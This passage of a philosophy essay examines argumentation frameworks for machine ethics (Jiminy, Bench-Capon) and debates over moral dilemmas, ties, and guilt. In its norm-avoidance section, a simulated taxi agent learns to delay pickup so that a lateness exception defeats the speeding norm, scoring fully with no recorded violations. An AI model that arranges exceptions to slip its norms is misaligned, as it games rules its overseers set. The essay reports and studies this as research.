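Bench-Capon calls an argument subjectively acceptable if at least one audience accepts it, and objectively acceptable if every audience does. All four of the counsellor's arguments are subjectively acceptable, but none is objectively acceptable. Every audience accepts an argument that nothing attacks. Bench-Capon also treats fact as a value that every audience ranks first, so every audience accepts a5 (that the office is now open) and rejects a4.

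An attack between two arguments that promote the same value also succeeds for every audience, because nobody can rank a value above itself. Suppose the client had once told the counsellor to forget her promise if he ever sounded serious. An argument based on that instruction attacks a3 and, like a3, promotes trust. Nothing attacks the new argument, so every audience accepts it and rejects a3. The audiences now disagree only about a1 and a2, because they disagree about whether the brother's safety matters more than the client's trust.

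The same feature explains why the method cannot help Sophie. Her arguments for saving each child promote the same value and attack each other, so every audience faces the same deadlock. Bench-Capon proved that each audience has exactly one preferred extension if no cycle of attacks stays within a single value, but Sophie's two arguments form such a cycle.

### Jiminy and the smart home

Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre (2018), in *Building Jiminy Cricket*, proposed using argumentation to combine the norms of everyone with a stake in what a machine does. They named the proposal after the cricket who serves as Pinocchio's conscience. In their example, a house with cameras and air sensors detects marijuana in a teenager's room, in a place where possessing it is illegal. The house can do nothing, alert the parents, or alert the police as well. The arguments are as follows:

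- **The family:** The parents should deal with bad behaviour, so the house should not call the police.
- **The law:** A minor who smokes marijuana behaves illegally, so the house should call the police.
- **The manufacturer:** The house should do good to its customers, so it should not report them.
- **The teenager:** If the drug is medicine, smoking it does not count as illegal behaviour.
- **The sensors:** The smoking is recreational.

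Nothing attacks the sensors' evidence, so it defeats the teenager's excuse. Two preferred extensions remain, and both contain the evidence. One also contains the law's argument, and the other also contains the arguments of the family and the manufacturer.

To choose between them, Liao and colleagues attach values to the norms and rank those values in this order: legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, doing good to customers, and health. The law's side promotes legality and health, while the other side promotes every value except legality. Comparing two sets of values requires a further rule, a lifting principle, and they consider two. When the values form a single ranking, the "democratic" principle amounts to comparing the highest value in each set, and the "elitist" principle to comparing the lowest. The house calls the police under the democratic principle, because legality ranks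 first, but the two sides tie under the elitist principle, because health is the lowest value on each side.

This tie depends on a seemingly minor detail. The family's side promotes health only because that value is attached to the norm that smoking marijuana is bad behaviour. If a designer removed the value from that norm, the lowest value on the family's side would be doing good to customers, which ranks above health. Under the elitist principle, the house should then not call the police. The family's case would win because it had one consideration fewer in its favour, which is hard to defend. The democratic principle avoids this, but with legality ranked first, it ranks any extension that promotes legality above any that does not. Liao and colleagues had wanted to avoid always putting the law above the other stakeholders.

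Benoît Alcaraz's doctoral thesis, *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), describes a later version of Jiminy that first checks whether the arguments settle the conflict by themselves, then pools the stakeholders' norms in case their combined knowledge settles it. As a last resort, it applies rules about which stakeholder prevails in the given context. Alcaraz points out that stakeholders have to reveal all their arguments in advance and that others may use these against them, so a manufacturer has an incentive to hold some back.

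### Escaping a norm by causing its defeat

Alcaraz adapted Jiminy to supervise agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most points. After each action, a "judge" builds a graph for every norm from the stakeholders' arguments. For example, a norm against stopping on the road has an exception for taxis, but a free parking space nearby defeats the exception and restores the norm. The agent commits a violation if it breaks a norm in the grounded extension. It learns to minimise violations first and maximise its points second. If a norm is still undecided after the judge has applied a ranking of the stakeholders, breaking it does not count as a violation.

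In one simulation, a taxi had to collect a passenger and deliver them to a building. Running late overrode a norm against speeding, and the taxi counted as late whenever it had a passenger in the evening. The taxi lost fewer points by driving fast, and none by waiting without a passenger. It learned to wait for evening before collecting the passenger, so that it could speed. It earned the maximum score of 140.5 points without violating any norms.

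Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. People do it too. Part of the rise in dog adoptions during the Covid-19 lockdowns came from people who wanted an exemption from the rule to stay at home. O'Reilly's decision to leave the heat off is different because it keeps the Colonel's order from ever applying, whereas the taxi's norm does apply and the taxi arranges for an exception to defeat it. Dung's definitions cannot be used to identify norm avoidance, because a graph shows that an exception holds but not who brought it about.

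Alcaraz describes two situations in which it is legitimate not to comply with a defeated norm. In the first, outside events defeated the norm and the agent cannot reach its goal while complying. In the second, the agent defeated the norm while properly pursuing a different goal that it could not reach otherwise. His formal definition seems to require both at once, but in his test cases either one is enough.

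He compared an agent that only maximises points with three alternatives, all of which minimise violations first:

- **Lex** next avoids breaking norms whose defeat the agent itself caused, and then maximises points.
- **Lex-C** adds two aims before points: reaching the agent's goals, and complying even with norms that outside events have defeated.
- **Lex-O** also excuses an agent that defeated a norm while pursuing another goal without breaking any norm.

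| Test | Correct conduct | Points only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An obstacle blocks a car's road, with no detour | Drive on the pavement | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An obstacle blocks the road, with a detour | Take the detour | no | no | yes | yes |
| A household may buy from the national grid only if it draws too little from a shared pool | Draw enough and buy nothing | no | yes | yes | yes |
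| The same, but it can draw less in order to share with neighbours | Share, then buy | no | no | no | yes |
| A tram may speed only if it is late | Leave on time | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The same, but serving a crowded stop is a separate goal | Wait, then keep to the limit | no | yes | yes | yes |

The points-only agent therefore behaved correctly in one test out of six, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. But these are tiny, deterministic simulations, and Alcaraz wrote them to cover the cases that his own definition distinguishes. Lex-O's perfect score shows that it implements the definition, but not that the definition is right. Alcaraz accepts that some people may disagree with him about the household that shares its energy, and suggests that they should prefer Lex-C.

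In both tram tests, the tram can wait to pick up more passengers, but whether this is acceptable depends on the goals its designer listed. In the first test, waiting only earns the tram points, so waiting and then speeding is a trick. In the second, serving those passengers is a listed goal, so the tram may wait. An agent counts as responsible for defeating a norm if another available action would have made the defeat less likely. A driver who stops to help at an accident is therefore responsible for running late, and whether Lex-O excuses her for speeding afterwards depends on whether the designer listed helping as a goal.

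### Does the graph explain the decision?

Supporters of argumentation claim that it makes decisions easier to explain. In Jiminy, an explanation starts with the argument for the chosen action and shows that each argument attacking it fails because an accepted argument attacks that one in turn. It also presents the rival extension for comparison. This works well for the teenager's excuse. The law's argument survives because the excuse depends on a medical purpose, and the sensors show that there was none.

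It works less well for the main conflict. The law's argument is acceptable because the family's argument fails, and the family's argument fails because the law's argument attacks it. The same reasoning would work in reverse. Only the ranking of values and the lifting principle break this circle, and Liao and colleagues simply assume a ranking. A parent who asks why the house called the police can learn that legality came first, but not why it should. She still learns more than she would from two total costs, because she can see which objections the decision overrode and which rested on a mistake.

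Explanations become less direct when an agent learns from the arguments. Alcaraz suggests removing the stakeholders' models after training to protect their privacy, and reconnecting them if the agent causes an accident. An investigator could then find out which norms were in force at the time. But the agent would have acted on the numbers it had learned, so the argument graph would not show why it chose that action.

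A more serious objection is that the moral decision can be hidden in technical settings. A designer who selects "weakest link" from a menu may not realise that she has told a counsellor to keep a threat secret, or that switching from the democratic to the elitist principle means the police no longer have priority. Other methods depend on similar choices, such as the weights in a sum of violation costs, but most people would recognise a weight on human safety as a moral choice.

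The objection is a good reason to test the settings, but not to abandon the method. A designer can run the same arguments through several kinds of extension and several principles to see whether the verdict changes. When the duty to warn outranks each of the counsellor's other norms and each argument uses only one norm, every combination yields the verdict that she should warn the brother. When she has to write the threat down first, the weakest-link and last-link principles give opposite verdicts, and someone has to decide whether to let a rule about note-taking determine how much the brother's safety counts.

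## What should the agent do when no norm outranks the rest?

Suppose the counsellor cannot rank her duty to warn people in danger (n1) against her duty to keep confidences (n2). Rulebooks, defeasible logics and argumentation frameworks then yield no verdict. She still has to act, and what counts as a good reason for her choice depends partly on why she cannot rank the norms. They may be equally important, or they may be incomparable, meaning that neither is more important and they are not equally important either.

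### A test for ties

The person who accidentally promised dinner tonight to each of two identical twins faces a tie, whereas Sartre's student, torn between his mother and his country, does not seem to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out a test for telling such cases apart, which the philosopher Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument:

1. Option A is neither better nor worse than option B.
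2. A slightly improved version of A, called A+, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. So A and B are not equally good either.

The last step follows because anything better than one of two equally good options is also better than the other. In Joseph Raz's example, someone can become a lawyer or a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. By this test, only the twins' case is a tie, since a shorter drive would settle the choice, whereas a more comfortable boat would not sway the student.

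The improvement has to be relevant to the choice. A promised bedtime story gives Sophie no reason to save one child over the other, but that may be because the story has no place in her decision, much as Colin's promise excluded public education from his decision about a school. Her options need not be incomparable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that her two obligations come from the same consideration and may be equally strong. A better test would give one child a slightly higher chance of surviving the camp. If that gave Sophie a reason to choose that child, her original options were tied.

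Regret is a poor test of incomparability. James Griffin observed that people can mistake irreplaceability for incomparability. Someone who prefers vanilla may choose two scoops of it over one of chocolate and still miss the chocolate, although she had no doubt which was better. The student would miss something whichever duty he chose, even if one clearly prevailed.

Philosophers also disagree about what it means when a small improvement makes no difference. *The small improvement argument* (2008) objects that the test does not distinguish incomparability from vagueness. "Better than" may have borderline cases, as "bald" does, so that it is neither true nor false that staying is better than leaving. In *The possibility of parity*, Chang (2002) argues instead that two things can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was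 more creative than the other, and their work is too different for them to have been equally creative. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a bad sculptor. Imagine a line of sculptors from the bad one up to Michelangelo, each only slightly more creative than the last. Chang thinks that so small a difference cannot turn a comparable pair of artists into an incomparable one, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

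Chang holds that an agent can justify choosing either of two options that are on a par, but neither of two that are incomparable. Amartya Sen requires only that no alternative be better than the one chosen. On that view, the student may stay or leave however philosophers classify his options. Sen's view seems right for someone who cannot avoid choosing, especially if doing neither would plainly be worse.

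### Horty's two logics

In 2003, Horty described two logics for reasoning about unresolved conflicts, one of which develops a proposal by Bas van Fraassen. Both start from a list of prima facie obligations, some stronger than others, and process it in the same way:

1. Keep the obligations whose conditions hold.
2. Remove any that conflict with a stronger one. The rest are *binding*.
3. Find every maximal consistent set of binding obligations, meaning a set that the agent can meet in full but could not if it included any other binding obligation.

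A set requires an act if the agent cannot meet the whole set without doing it. The logics then differ in the same way as the credulous and sceptical readings of Horty's later theory of defaults:

- **The conflict account:** the agent ought to do A if at least one maximal consistent set requires A.
- **The disjunctive account:** the agent ought to do A if every maximal consistent set requires A.

Suppose the person who promised the two dinners has also promised to phone her father, and has told a neighbour, less seriously, that she will stay at home. The promise to the neighbour conflicts with stronger promises, so step 2 removes it. The three remaining binding obligations form two maximal consistent sets, each containing the phone call and dinner with a different twin.

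| Ought she to … | Conflict account | Disjunctive account |
|---|---|---|
| dine with the first twin? | yes | no |
| dine with the second twin? | yes | no |
| avoid dining with the first twin? | yes | no |
| dine with both? | no | no |
| dine with one or the other? | yes | yes |
| phone her father? | yes | yes |
| stay at home? | no | no |

Agglomeration holds on the disjunctive account but not on the conflict account. The two accounts give nearly the same practical advice. On both, she ought to phone her father and go to one of the dinners, and she ought not to stay at home. They differ on whether she will have failed to do something she ought to have done.

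The same method gives the counsellor some guidance. If n1 and n2 are unranked against each other and n1 is stronger than n3 and n4, only n1 and n2 are binding. On the disjunctive account, she ought to either warn the brother or keep the secret from everyone, so she must not tell only the colleague.

Neither logic distinguishes a tie from incomparability, because each uses only the fact that neither obligation is stronger. Suppose the host has made a minor promise to a babysitter that she can keep only by dining with the first twin, who lives nearby. That promise conflicts with the stronger one to the second twin, so step 2 removes it, and the disjunctive account still leaves both dinners open. This would be the right result for the student, whose choice should not depend on a minor promise. But the twins' dinners are otherwise equal, so one would expect the minor promise to count. An agent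 who knows she faces a tie therefore has to reconsider the reasons the logic removed.

### Is the disjunction her only obligation?

Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, accepts that some conflicts are insoluble but denies that they create dilemmas. He argues partly that dilemmas contradict principles of deontic logic, including some that are more secure than agglomeration. He also argues that an all-things-considered obligation is what the strongest moral reasons support. Neither of the promises to the twins is stronger than the other, so the strongest reasons don't support either dinner in particular. But she has a strong reason to dine with one twin or the other and only a weak reason to stay at home, so her only all-things-considered obligation is to dine with one of them.

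Brink also uses this analysis against noncognitivism, the view that moral judgements do not express beliefs. A familiar argument for that view is that a person can have conflicting obligations, like conflicting desires, without having made a mistake, whereas conflicting beliefs cannot all be true. But if insoluble conflicts leave only a disjunctive obligation, they contain no conflicting all-things-considered judgements for the noncognitivist to explain.

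Horty replied that no conceptual argument excludes conflicts between all-things-considered obligations. The reason is that "strongest" can mean either "stronger than every rival" or "not weaker than any rival". When two runners tie for first, one can say that both ran the fastest time or that neither ran faster than all the others, and the meanings of the words don't determine which description to use. If an all-things-considered obligation must defeat its rivals, the host has only a disjunctive obligation, to do one thing or the other, but if it need only be undefeated, she has two obligations that conflict.

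Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, reaches a similar conclusion about an argument by Earl Conee, which runs as follows:

1. If an act is obligatory, the agent must do it to satisfy morality.
2. If she must do it to satisfy morality, she does it in all the morally best lives still open to her.
3. She cannot do two incompatible acts in the same life.
4. So two incompatible acts are never both obligatory.

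Step 2 assumes that morality demands the best. Conee noted that he could weaken it to say that the host does the act in every life that is "good enough", but Vallentyne points out that this standard could be comparative or fixed. If it is comparative, such as "at least as good as half of the alternatives", some life is always good enough, and the argument works. If it is fixed, such as "breaks no promise", there may be no such life. The host would then fall short whatever she did, and the argument would fail. Defenders of dilemmas typically accept some fixed standard, so Conee's argument assumes what they deny. Vallentyne concludes that nobody can settle the dispute without taking a position on what morality requires.

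The host made each twin a separate promise, so it is odd to say that the host's only obligation was to have dinner with one or the other. The English court likewise treated each obligation as separate when it held a company to two contracts, although the company had a ship for only one. But Brink can say that each promise remains a prima facie obligation, and that this is enough to explain why the disappointed twin has a complaint.

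### When norms forbid every option

The disjunctive account seemed natural for a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning people. It is just as plausible for a donor who can afford to give to only one of several good charities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that few people would say she fails morally no matter which she picks. In both cases, helping one or another is what the agent can do and what anyone could reasonably ask of her.

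It sounds less natural when norms forbid every option. Vallentyne (1989), in *Two types of moral dilemmas*, argues that the case against obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against these prohibition dilemmas. His later paper explains the difference by separating two senses of "obligatory":

- An act is *weakly* obligatory if no alternative to it is permissible.
- An act is *strongly* obligatory if no alternative to it is permissible and the act itself is permissible.

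An act is weakly obligatory if every alternative is impermissible, and strongly obligatory if it is also permissible itself. Two incompatible acts can therefore both be weakly obligatory, but they can't both be strongly obligatory. Vallentyne imagines a club whose rules absolutely forbid breaking a promise. If a member makes two conflicting promises, the rules forbid everything she can do, so every option is weakly obligatory. The rules are harsh but coherent. However, they give her no guidance because all her options have the same status, which is why Vallentyne regards strong obligation as the more important notion.

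Horty's disjunctive logic treats conflicting obligations differently from conflicting prohibitions. When two obligations to rescue conflict, the agent ought to carry out one of them, so she may not swim away. When equally strong norms forbid her to do A and forbid her not to do A, one maximal consistent set requires A and the other requires not doing A. It follows only that she ought to do A or not do it, which she will satisfy whatever she does. The logic therefore permits both options, even though the norms forbid both.

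A third option makes the problem worse. If Sophie has a duty to save each child, the disjunctive account requires her to save one of them. But suppose the same case is described as three prohibitions, against giving up the older child, giving up the younger, and refusing to choose. She can obey any two by breaking the third, so there are three maximal consistent sets, and the disjunction covers all three options, including the refusal that would kill both children. Strengthening the prohibition on refusing does not help, because it conflicts with the other two only when they are taken together, and step 2 checks only for a conflict with a single stronger obligation.

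Defenders of the disjunctive account can avoid this by applying it to the least bad actions instead of to the norms. Refusing is worse than saving either child, so Sophie must rule it out and may then choose which child to save. Michael Zimmerman's view is similar, since he bases the disjunctive requirement on the best she can do. The revised account gives the right advice, though many people will still be reluctant to say that she has an obligation to give up one child or the other. A stranger whom a rescuer cannot reach has lost only the help that someone else received, but when norms forbid every option, somebody suffers what a norm was supposed to protect them from.

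*The Moral Theory Behind Moral Dilemmas* argues that philosophers could settle the debate by asking whether there can be an absolute prohibition on allowing something. An absolute prohibition on killing never conflicts with itself, because anyone can always obey it by not killing. If morality also absolutely prohibited allowing a killing, someone who could stop a murderer only by killing a bystander would break one prohibition or the other. Neither could be overridden, so "do either" would need some justification other than a tie between them. Anyone who thinks that prohibitions on allowing harm are strong but not absolute can keep the disjunctive account.

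### Lots, delay and commitment

If two people have equal claims, drawing lots gives each the same chance and does not require the agent to prefer one of them. The host could toss a coin to choose which twin to dine with. This may be fairer than choosing the shorter drive, which benefits only the host. The twin who lives further away might reasonably object that she was made the same promise and should not lose because of where she lives. So an option can be slightly better for the agent without her being entitled to choose it for that reason.

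Fairness doesn't always require tossing a coin. A rescuer who stopped to toss one while two people were drowning might lose both, and swimming to the nearer person shows no favouritism. A lottery is also unsuitable when one claim is stronger. If n1 overrides the counsellor's other norms, tossing a coin would give the brother only an even chance of a warning that she owes him. She has reason to leave the choice to chance only once she has decided that neither requirement prevails.

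A lot does less for incomparable options. If the student tosses a coin, he will reach a decision, but his mother and his country were not asking for equal chances of the same good. Lots can also make small improvements matter again, as in a problem that Caspar Hare raised in 2010. Suppose the student can choose between two ways of using the coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First arrangement | he stays, with a small gift of money | he leaves, with a small gift of money |
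| Second arrangement | he leaves | he stays |

Each arrangement gives him an even chance of staying, and the first adds some money whatever happens, so it seems obviously better. Yet if the coin lands heads, staying with the money is no better than leaving, and if it lands tails, leaving with the money is no better than staying. Hare thinks one should take the improvement anyway. If he is right, the student can have a clear reason to prefer one lottery even though its result is certain to be no better than the other's.

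It also matters whether the agent can undo her choice. Plato's borrower can keep the weapons today and return them when the owner recovers, and the student can stay this month and leave next month. Keeping an option open is especially valuable when the agent suspects that one requirement prevails but does not yet know which, because she may find out. It is less useful in a true tie, where she has nothing more to learn about which requirement is stronger. Delay can also be irreversible. The counsellor cannot take back a warning, and if she stays silent today she can still warn the brother tomorrow, but the client may attack him tonight.

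The agent may also settle the matter by committing to one option. Chang distinguishes "given" reasons, which come from the facts, from "will-based" reasons, which a person creates by an act of will. When the given reasons leave two options on a par, an agent can commit to one and so gain a reason to stick to it. This answers the worry that choosing freely between such options could leave people worse off. Someone might give up a musical career for a legal one, then give up law for a slightly worse musical career, and finally pay to get her original musical career back. No single step seems unjustified, but she ends up where she began, with less money.

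John Broome suggests another way to avoid such a cycle. Choosing law over music also means choosing it over any worse musical career, so a person who later accepts such a career must repudiate her earlier decision. Broome sees nothing irrational in changing one's mind, but he finds something puzzling about endorsing both decisions at once.

These ideas fit career choices better than moral conflicts like the student's, in which other people have claims on him. Committing to the Free French may give him a reason not to turn back at the Spanish border, but it doesn't make his mother need him less. His commitment matters more once others rely on it. If he tells her he will stay, and she turns down an offer to live with relatives because of it, he gains an ordinary moral reason to keep his word.

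### Can a permitted choice still be wrong?

On the disjunctive account, a host who dines with one twin does everything she ought to do, all things considered, but on the conflict account she fails to meet an obligation that nothing overrode.

Even if the agent may choose either option, she may not choose for just any reason. A rescuer may save either of two drowning strangers, but she acts wrongly if she picks one because the other is black, or because a relative on the beach offers her money. The disjunctive account needs to add a norm about how to choose, and the person she leaves behind could complain that she broke it. That complaint would be about unfair treatment, and would not imply that she should have saved him instead.

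If the host chooses fairly, it is harder to say what she has done wrong. She has fallen short of the fixed standard "break no promise", but nobody can tell her which dinner she should have attended instead, because whichever twin she disappointed would have had the same complaint. Calling her choice wrong by that standard cannot help her choose, though it may affect what the disappointed twin can expect of her the next morning.

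## Is guilt fitting after the best available choice?

Suppose a host has promised dinner to each of two identical twins. She tosses a coin, dines with the first, and feels guilty about the second. A friend might tell her to stop feeling guilty, since she chose fairly and could not have kept both promises. Some philosophers would side with the host. They argue that if guilt is fitting whichever twin she lets down, then she did wrong either way, and her conflict was a genuine dilemma.

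An emotion is fitting when its object is the way the emotion presents it. Fear fits a dangerous dog but not a harmless one, even if the fear is natural in someone whom a dog once bit. A feeling can also be useful without fitting, as when a good student's baseless fear of failing makes her work harder. Decent people can have feelings that don't fit, too. Much of the argument about guilt depends on distinguishing whether it is fitting from whether it is natural, useful or something a decent person would feel.

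### The argument from moral remainders

Unlike the arguments from deontic logic, this one starts from what people feel. Applied to Sartre's student, it goes as follows:

1. If he leaves to fight, guilt about abandoning his mother is fitting.
2. If he stays with his mother, guilt about not fighting is fitting.
3. Guilt is fitting only if the person has done something wrong, all things considered.
4. So he does wrong whatever he does.

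The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, to establish the first two premises, defenders must show that his guilt would be appropriate whichever option he chose, not just that he would feel it. They rely mainly on our reaction to people who feel no guilt. If Sophie felt none about the child she gave up, we would think something was morally wrong with her, whichever child it was.

The third premise follows from a common account of guilt. Portmore's *Deserving to Suffer* defines guilt as the unpleasant experience of appreciating one's apparent culpability for having done wrong. If that is right, guilt misrepresents the situation of anyone who is not culpable. But this definition also makes the conclusion harder to accept, because Sophie would have to be blameworthy for her choice, and few people would say that of someone who was forced to make it.

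How much the conclusion matters depends on what "wrong" means. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* reserves the word for acts that are an appropriate ground for recrimination, condemnation, blame or guilt, and points out that the less one builds into the word, the less it matters whether there are dilemmas. If doing wrong meant only falling short of the standard "break no promise", almost everyone could agree that the host did wrong, since this would not imply that blame or guilt was appropriate.

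### Williams on the rejected "ought"

The best-known version of the argument is about regret, not guilt. Williams, in *Problems of the Self*, which includes his 1965 essay, compares moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. Suppose someone believes that a certain man became a minister in October 1964 and that he is a Conservative. If she learns that nobody who became a minister then is a Conservative, at least one of her beliefs will weaken, and once she decides that a belief is false she no longer has it. But finding out that she can't satisfy two desires together does not weaken either of them, and the one she gives up may come back as regret for what she missed.

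Williams thinks moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire. When the student decides to fight, he does not discover that he was wrong to think he owed his mother something. He may regret leaving her, or try to make it up to her, even if he is convinced he acted for the best.

Williams denies that regret is irrational in someone who has that conviction. He argues that an admirable moral agent cannot be very different from a decent human being, and that decent human beings do have such regrets. His extreme case is Agamemnon, who kills his daughter so that the Greek army can sail to Troy. Advisers could remind him of his duties as a commander, and he might even accept that he did the better thing. Even then, Williams writes, only "a glib moralist" would call him irrational for lying awake at night. Agamemnon lies awake because he is certain that he has killed his daughter, not because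 he doubts that he chose correctly.

Williams considers the objection that such regret is only natural distress at causing pain and has nothing to do with morality. He gives two answers. If someone thinks she ought not to cause needless suffering, and is distressed when she does, her distress may well be one way in which she holds that moral view. People can also regret breaking a promise, and that regret has to come from a moral thought, because nobody has a natural aversion to broken promises as such. The objector can still say that the regret is irrational but that admirable people are sometimes irrational. Williams calls this a new position, which "may well be correct". If it is, the regrets of decent people are not evidence that they left any moral requirement unmet.

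Williams mainly objects that many ethical theories get rid of the "ought" that the agent did not act on. R. M. Hare, for example, holds that a person in a moral conflict has to revise at least one of the principles that led to it. The student could then regret only that his principles had been too simple, and the same choice would never trouble him again. Williams thinks the student might instead learn to avoid such situations, because both requirements really apply in them.

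This is a good argument against Hare but a weaker one against Ross, who also thought that an overridden obligation remains in force. Williams finds it unclear how, in Ross's theory, a defeated claim can still have any influence. But Williams's own account has a similar gap. Fives (2024), in *Moral Obligation as a Conclusive Reason*, argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Most defeated reasons leave nothing to regret. Someone who takes the train because it is faster need not feel bad about passing up the cheaper bus. The most likely explanation for the difference is that the student's mother had a claim on him and the bus company did not, and Ross can say that too. Regret therefore supports the view that an obligation can remain in force after it is defeated, but it does not show that the student's obligations were undefeated.

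### Marcus on guilt

Marcus (1980) argued that guilt is the appropriate response to an unmet duty, even when the agent is not to blame for the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ruth Barcan Marcus* explains that she thought the duty stays in place because the agent could have met it. Plato's borrower, for example, ought to return the weapons and is able to. He cannot both return them and prevent harm, but he still has the duty to return them because only his own choice stops him.

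An opponent can accept every step except the last. If the borrower's duty to return the weapons is a prima facie obligation, it stays in place, but failing to meet a prima facie obligation is not in itself a wrong. The example also creates a problem for the argument from moral remainders. Almost everyone thinks that the borrower acts rightly and that his case is not a genuine dilemma. If guilt is fitting even for him, the third premise implies that he did wrong in keeping weapons from a man who had gone mad. So a defender has to drop the third premise, accept that an agent can do wrong by following the stronger requirement, or reserve guilt for cases such as Sophie's. The last option requires a ground for guilt other than breaking a norm, since the borrower broke one too.

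Marcus also thought guilt was useful because it motivates people to meet a further demand, which is to organise their lives and institutions so that dilemmas arise as rarely as possible. The host might start keeping a diary, and the counsellor might stop promising clients silence before hearing what they have to say. Marcus later accepted that this demand is burdensome and goes beyond duty, because a life free of moral conflict may not be a rich one. But guilt's usefulness doesn't make it fitting, any more than good marks make the student's fear of failing fitting. Regret might also motivate the same changes, since the host can want a diary without believing that she wronged anybody.

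### Regret or guilt?

McConnell and Conee objected that the argument assumes what it is meant to prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the objection by dividing guilt into two components. One is a painful feeling, and the other is the belief that one has done wrong, together with taking responsibility for it. Regret has the feeling without the belief. It is uncontroversial that the student should feel bad in some way after either choice, but anyone who claims he should feel guilt rather than just regret has already assumed that he did wrong.

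The strength of a feeling cannot settle whether guilt is fitting, because regret can also be intense. The philosopher Edmund Santurri imagined a battlefield medic who has to amputate a soldier's leg without enough anaesthetic. She will intensely regret the pain she inflicts, but she will be right not to think that she did wrong, since the operation saves his life. People can also regret things they had no part in, such as a fire at a neighbour's house. *An encompassing account of regret* (2025) describes regret as discomfort at a present or future situation that seems worse, given something we value, than it might have been. By that definition, regret could fit any norm conflict in which something of value is lost, whether or not the agent chose well.

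Defenders could reply that they find Sophie's guilt obviously appropriate, and that they are treating this judgement as evidence, as philosophers do with other judgements about cases, rather than assuming anything. But the judgement becomes less obvious when we consider alternatives to guilt other than indifference. We would be horrified by a mother who felt nothing, but not by one who grieved for her child all her life and thought about the choice every day without believing that she had done wrong. We seem to demand that her child's death matter enormously to Sophie, and she can meet that demand without guilt.

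Both sides rely on a clear distinction between guilt and regret. *Cousins of Regret* questions whether the distinctions between regret, remorse, shame and guilt are very deep, either psychologically or morally. If they aren't, the objection becomes somewhat less precise, but the original argument is weakened more because it infers wrongdoing from guilt in particular.

### The blameless driver

Some people also challenge the third premise because they think guilt can be appropriate when nobody has done wrong. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Bill is driving through a village on a snowy day when Johnny, aged seven, sledges carelessly down a side street, skids under Bill's car at a junction and dies instantly. Bill had the right of way, was within the speed limit and could not have seen the boy coming, but he still feels something best described as guilt or remorse.

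Bill did nothing wrong, and a friend might suggest that he see a therapist. Yet it would be disturbing if he said that the death was terrible but not his fault, and that he owed the parents no apology, even though he would be right about the fault. People who have caused great harm naturally wonder whether they are to blame, and few can stop feeling guilty when they learn that they are not.

Williams discussed a similar driver in a later essay and introduced the term "agent-regret" for what a person feels about something because she did it or caused it, even by accident. A bystander can regret the child's death as much as the driver does, but not as something she did.

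Sussman (2014) asks why the driver should feel something different in kind from what the bystanders feel if only luck separates them. He notes the temptation to explain agent-regret away as a mixture of remorse and ordinary regret that people fail to tell apart. He also argues that a view of morality can treat the driver's feeling as irrational and still count some forms of irrationality as virtues. There may be something objectionable about a person whose feelings are too responsive to moral reasons. This would explain why a calm and accurate Bill is so unsettling, without implying that his guilt would be fitting.

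However one classifies Bill's feeling, his case damages the argument from moral remainders. If he feels fitting guilt, the third premise is false, because he did nothing wrong. If his guilt is natural but not fitting, Sophie's may be too. If he feels agent-regret instead, Sophie may as well, and her feeling would then be fitting even if she did nothing wrong.

Bill only caused a death, whereas Sophie and the student chose what they did. A defender can point to this difference, and it may be why the student would have more to answer for than Bill. But choosing is not enough to make guilt fitting, because Santurri's medic also chose to inflict pain and did no wrong.

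### Guilt without a guilty verdict

Patricia Greenspan defends guilt in such cases without claiming that the driver is at fault. Greenspan (1992), in *Subjective Guilt and Responsibility*, argues that guilt feelings make sense even in someone who does not believe that he is guilty. She rejects three other accounts of the driver:

- Rawls denied that people in his position have real guilt feelings.
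- Gabriele Taylor accepted that they do, and based the feelings on the judgement that they caused the harm.
- Herbert Morris appealed to a "nonmoral" sense of guilt.

Greenspan extends her account to survivor's guilt and to guilt about what one's group has done. *Rationalizing Indirect Guilt* describes a survivor as someone who has received an undeserved benefit that she neither asked for nor wanted and cannot pass on to those who went without. Her guilt is puzzling because guilt is supposed to have practical consequences, and it is hard to say what she should do differently.

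One explanation of why people can feel guilty without believing that they did wrong is that they still see the act as wrong. *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* calls this the received account and gives the example of a man who no longer believes it is wrong to eat pork or mix meat with dairy, but may still feel a little guilty whenever he orders a Cuban sandwich. The host might similarly see her broken promise as a wrong while believing that she chose well. But this account only describes what guilt involves, and the man's discomfort doesn't show that he ought to order something else.

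Greenspan's view helps defenders of dilemmas answer the charge that Sophie's feeling is not really guilt, but it does not help them show that she did wrong. If guilt can be appropriate without fault, then appropriate guilt does not prove fault, and defenders must give up the third premise. Someone who accepts Greenspan's account therefore needs a separate reason to believe in dilemmas, and can then use the account to explain how people should feel in them.

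Greenspan's *Guilt and Virtue* (1994) takes this second approach. She suggests that even perfect virtue would seem to require guilt in response to a dilemma. This sounds contradictory, since a perfectly virtuous person should have nothing to feel guilty about, but she resolves it by distinguishing an agent's character from her record of moral action. Sophie's record would then include a terrible entry that does not count against her character. Greenspan also holds that justifying an agent's guilt differs from justifying other people's blame. This is attractive because it allows Sophie to feel guilty without allowing anyone else to blame her.

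*How Should One Feel?* (2002) argues the opposite, that a truly admirable agent would not have painful feelings such as guilt, remorse and regret after acting in a dilemma. It challenges three common reasons for approving of these feelings: they show our commitment to the values we did not act on, they are an understandable by-product of a good moral education, and they connect us to the wrongness of what we did. The first two are weak reasons to call guilt fitting, because a person can show her commitment in other ways and a good education can leave people with mistaken feelings. The third is a good reason only if the act was wrong. Extending the paper's conclusion to regret seems to go too far, since an agent who did not mind what happened to the student's mother would have missed a fact about the situation.

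### Losses that nobody should have to bear

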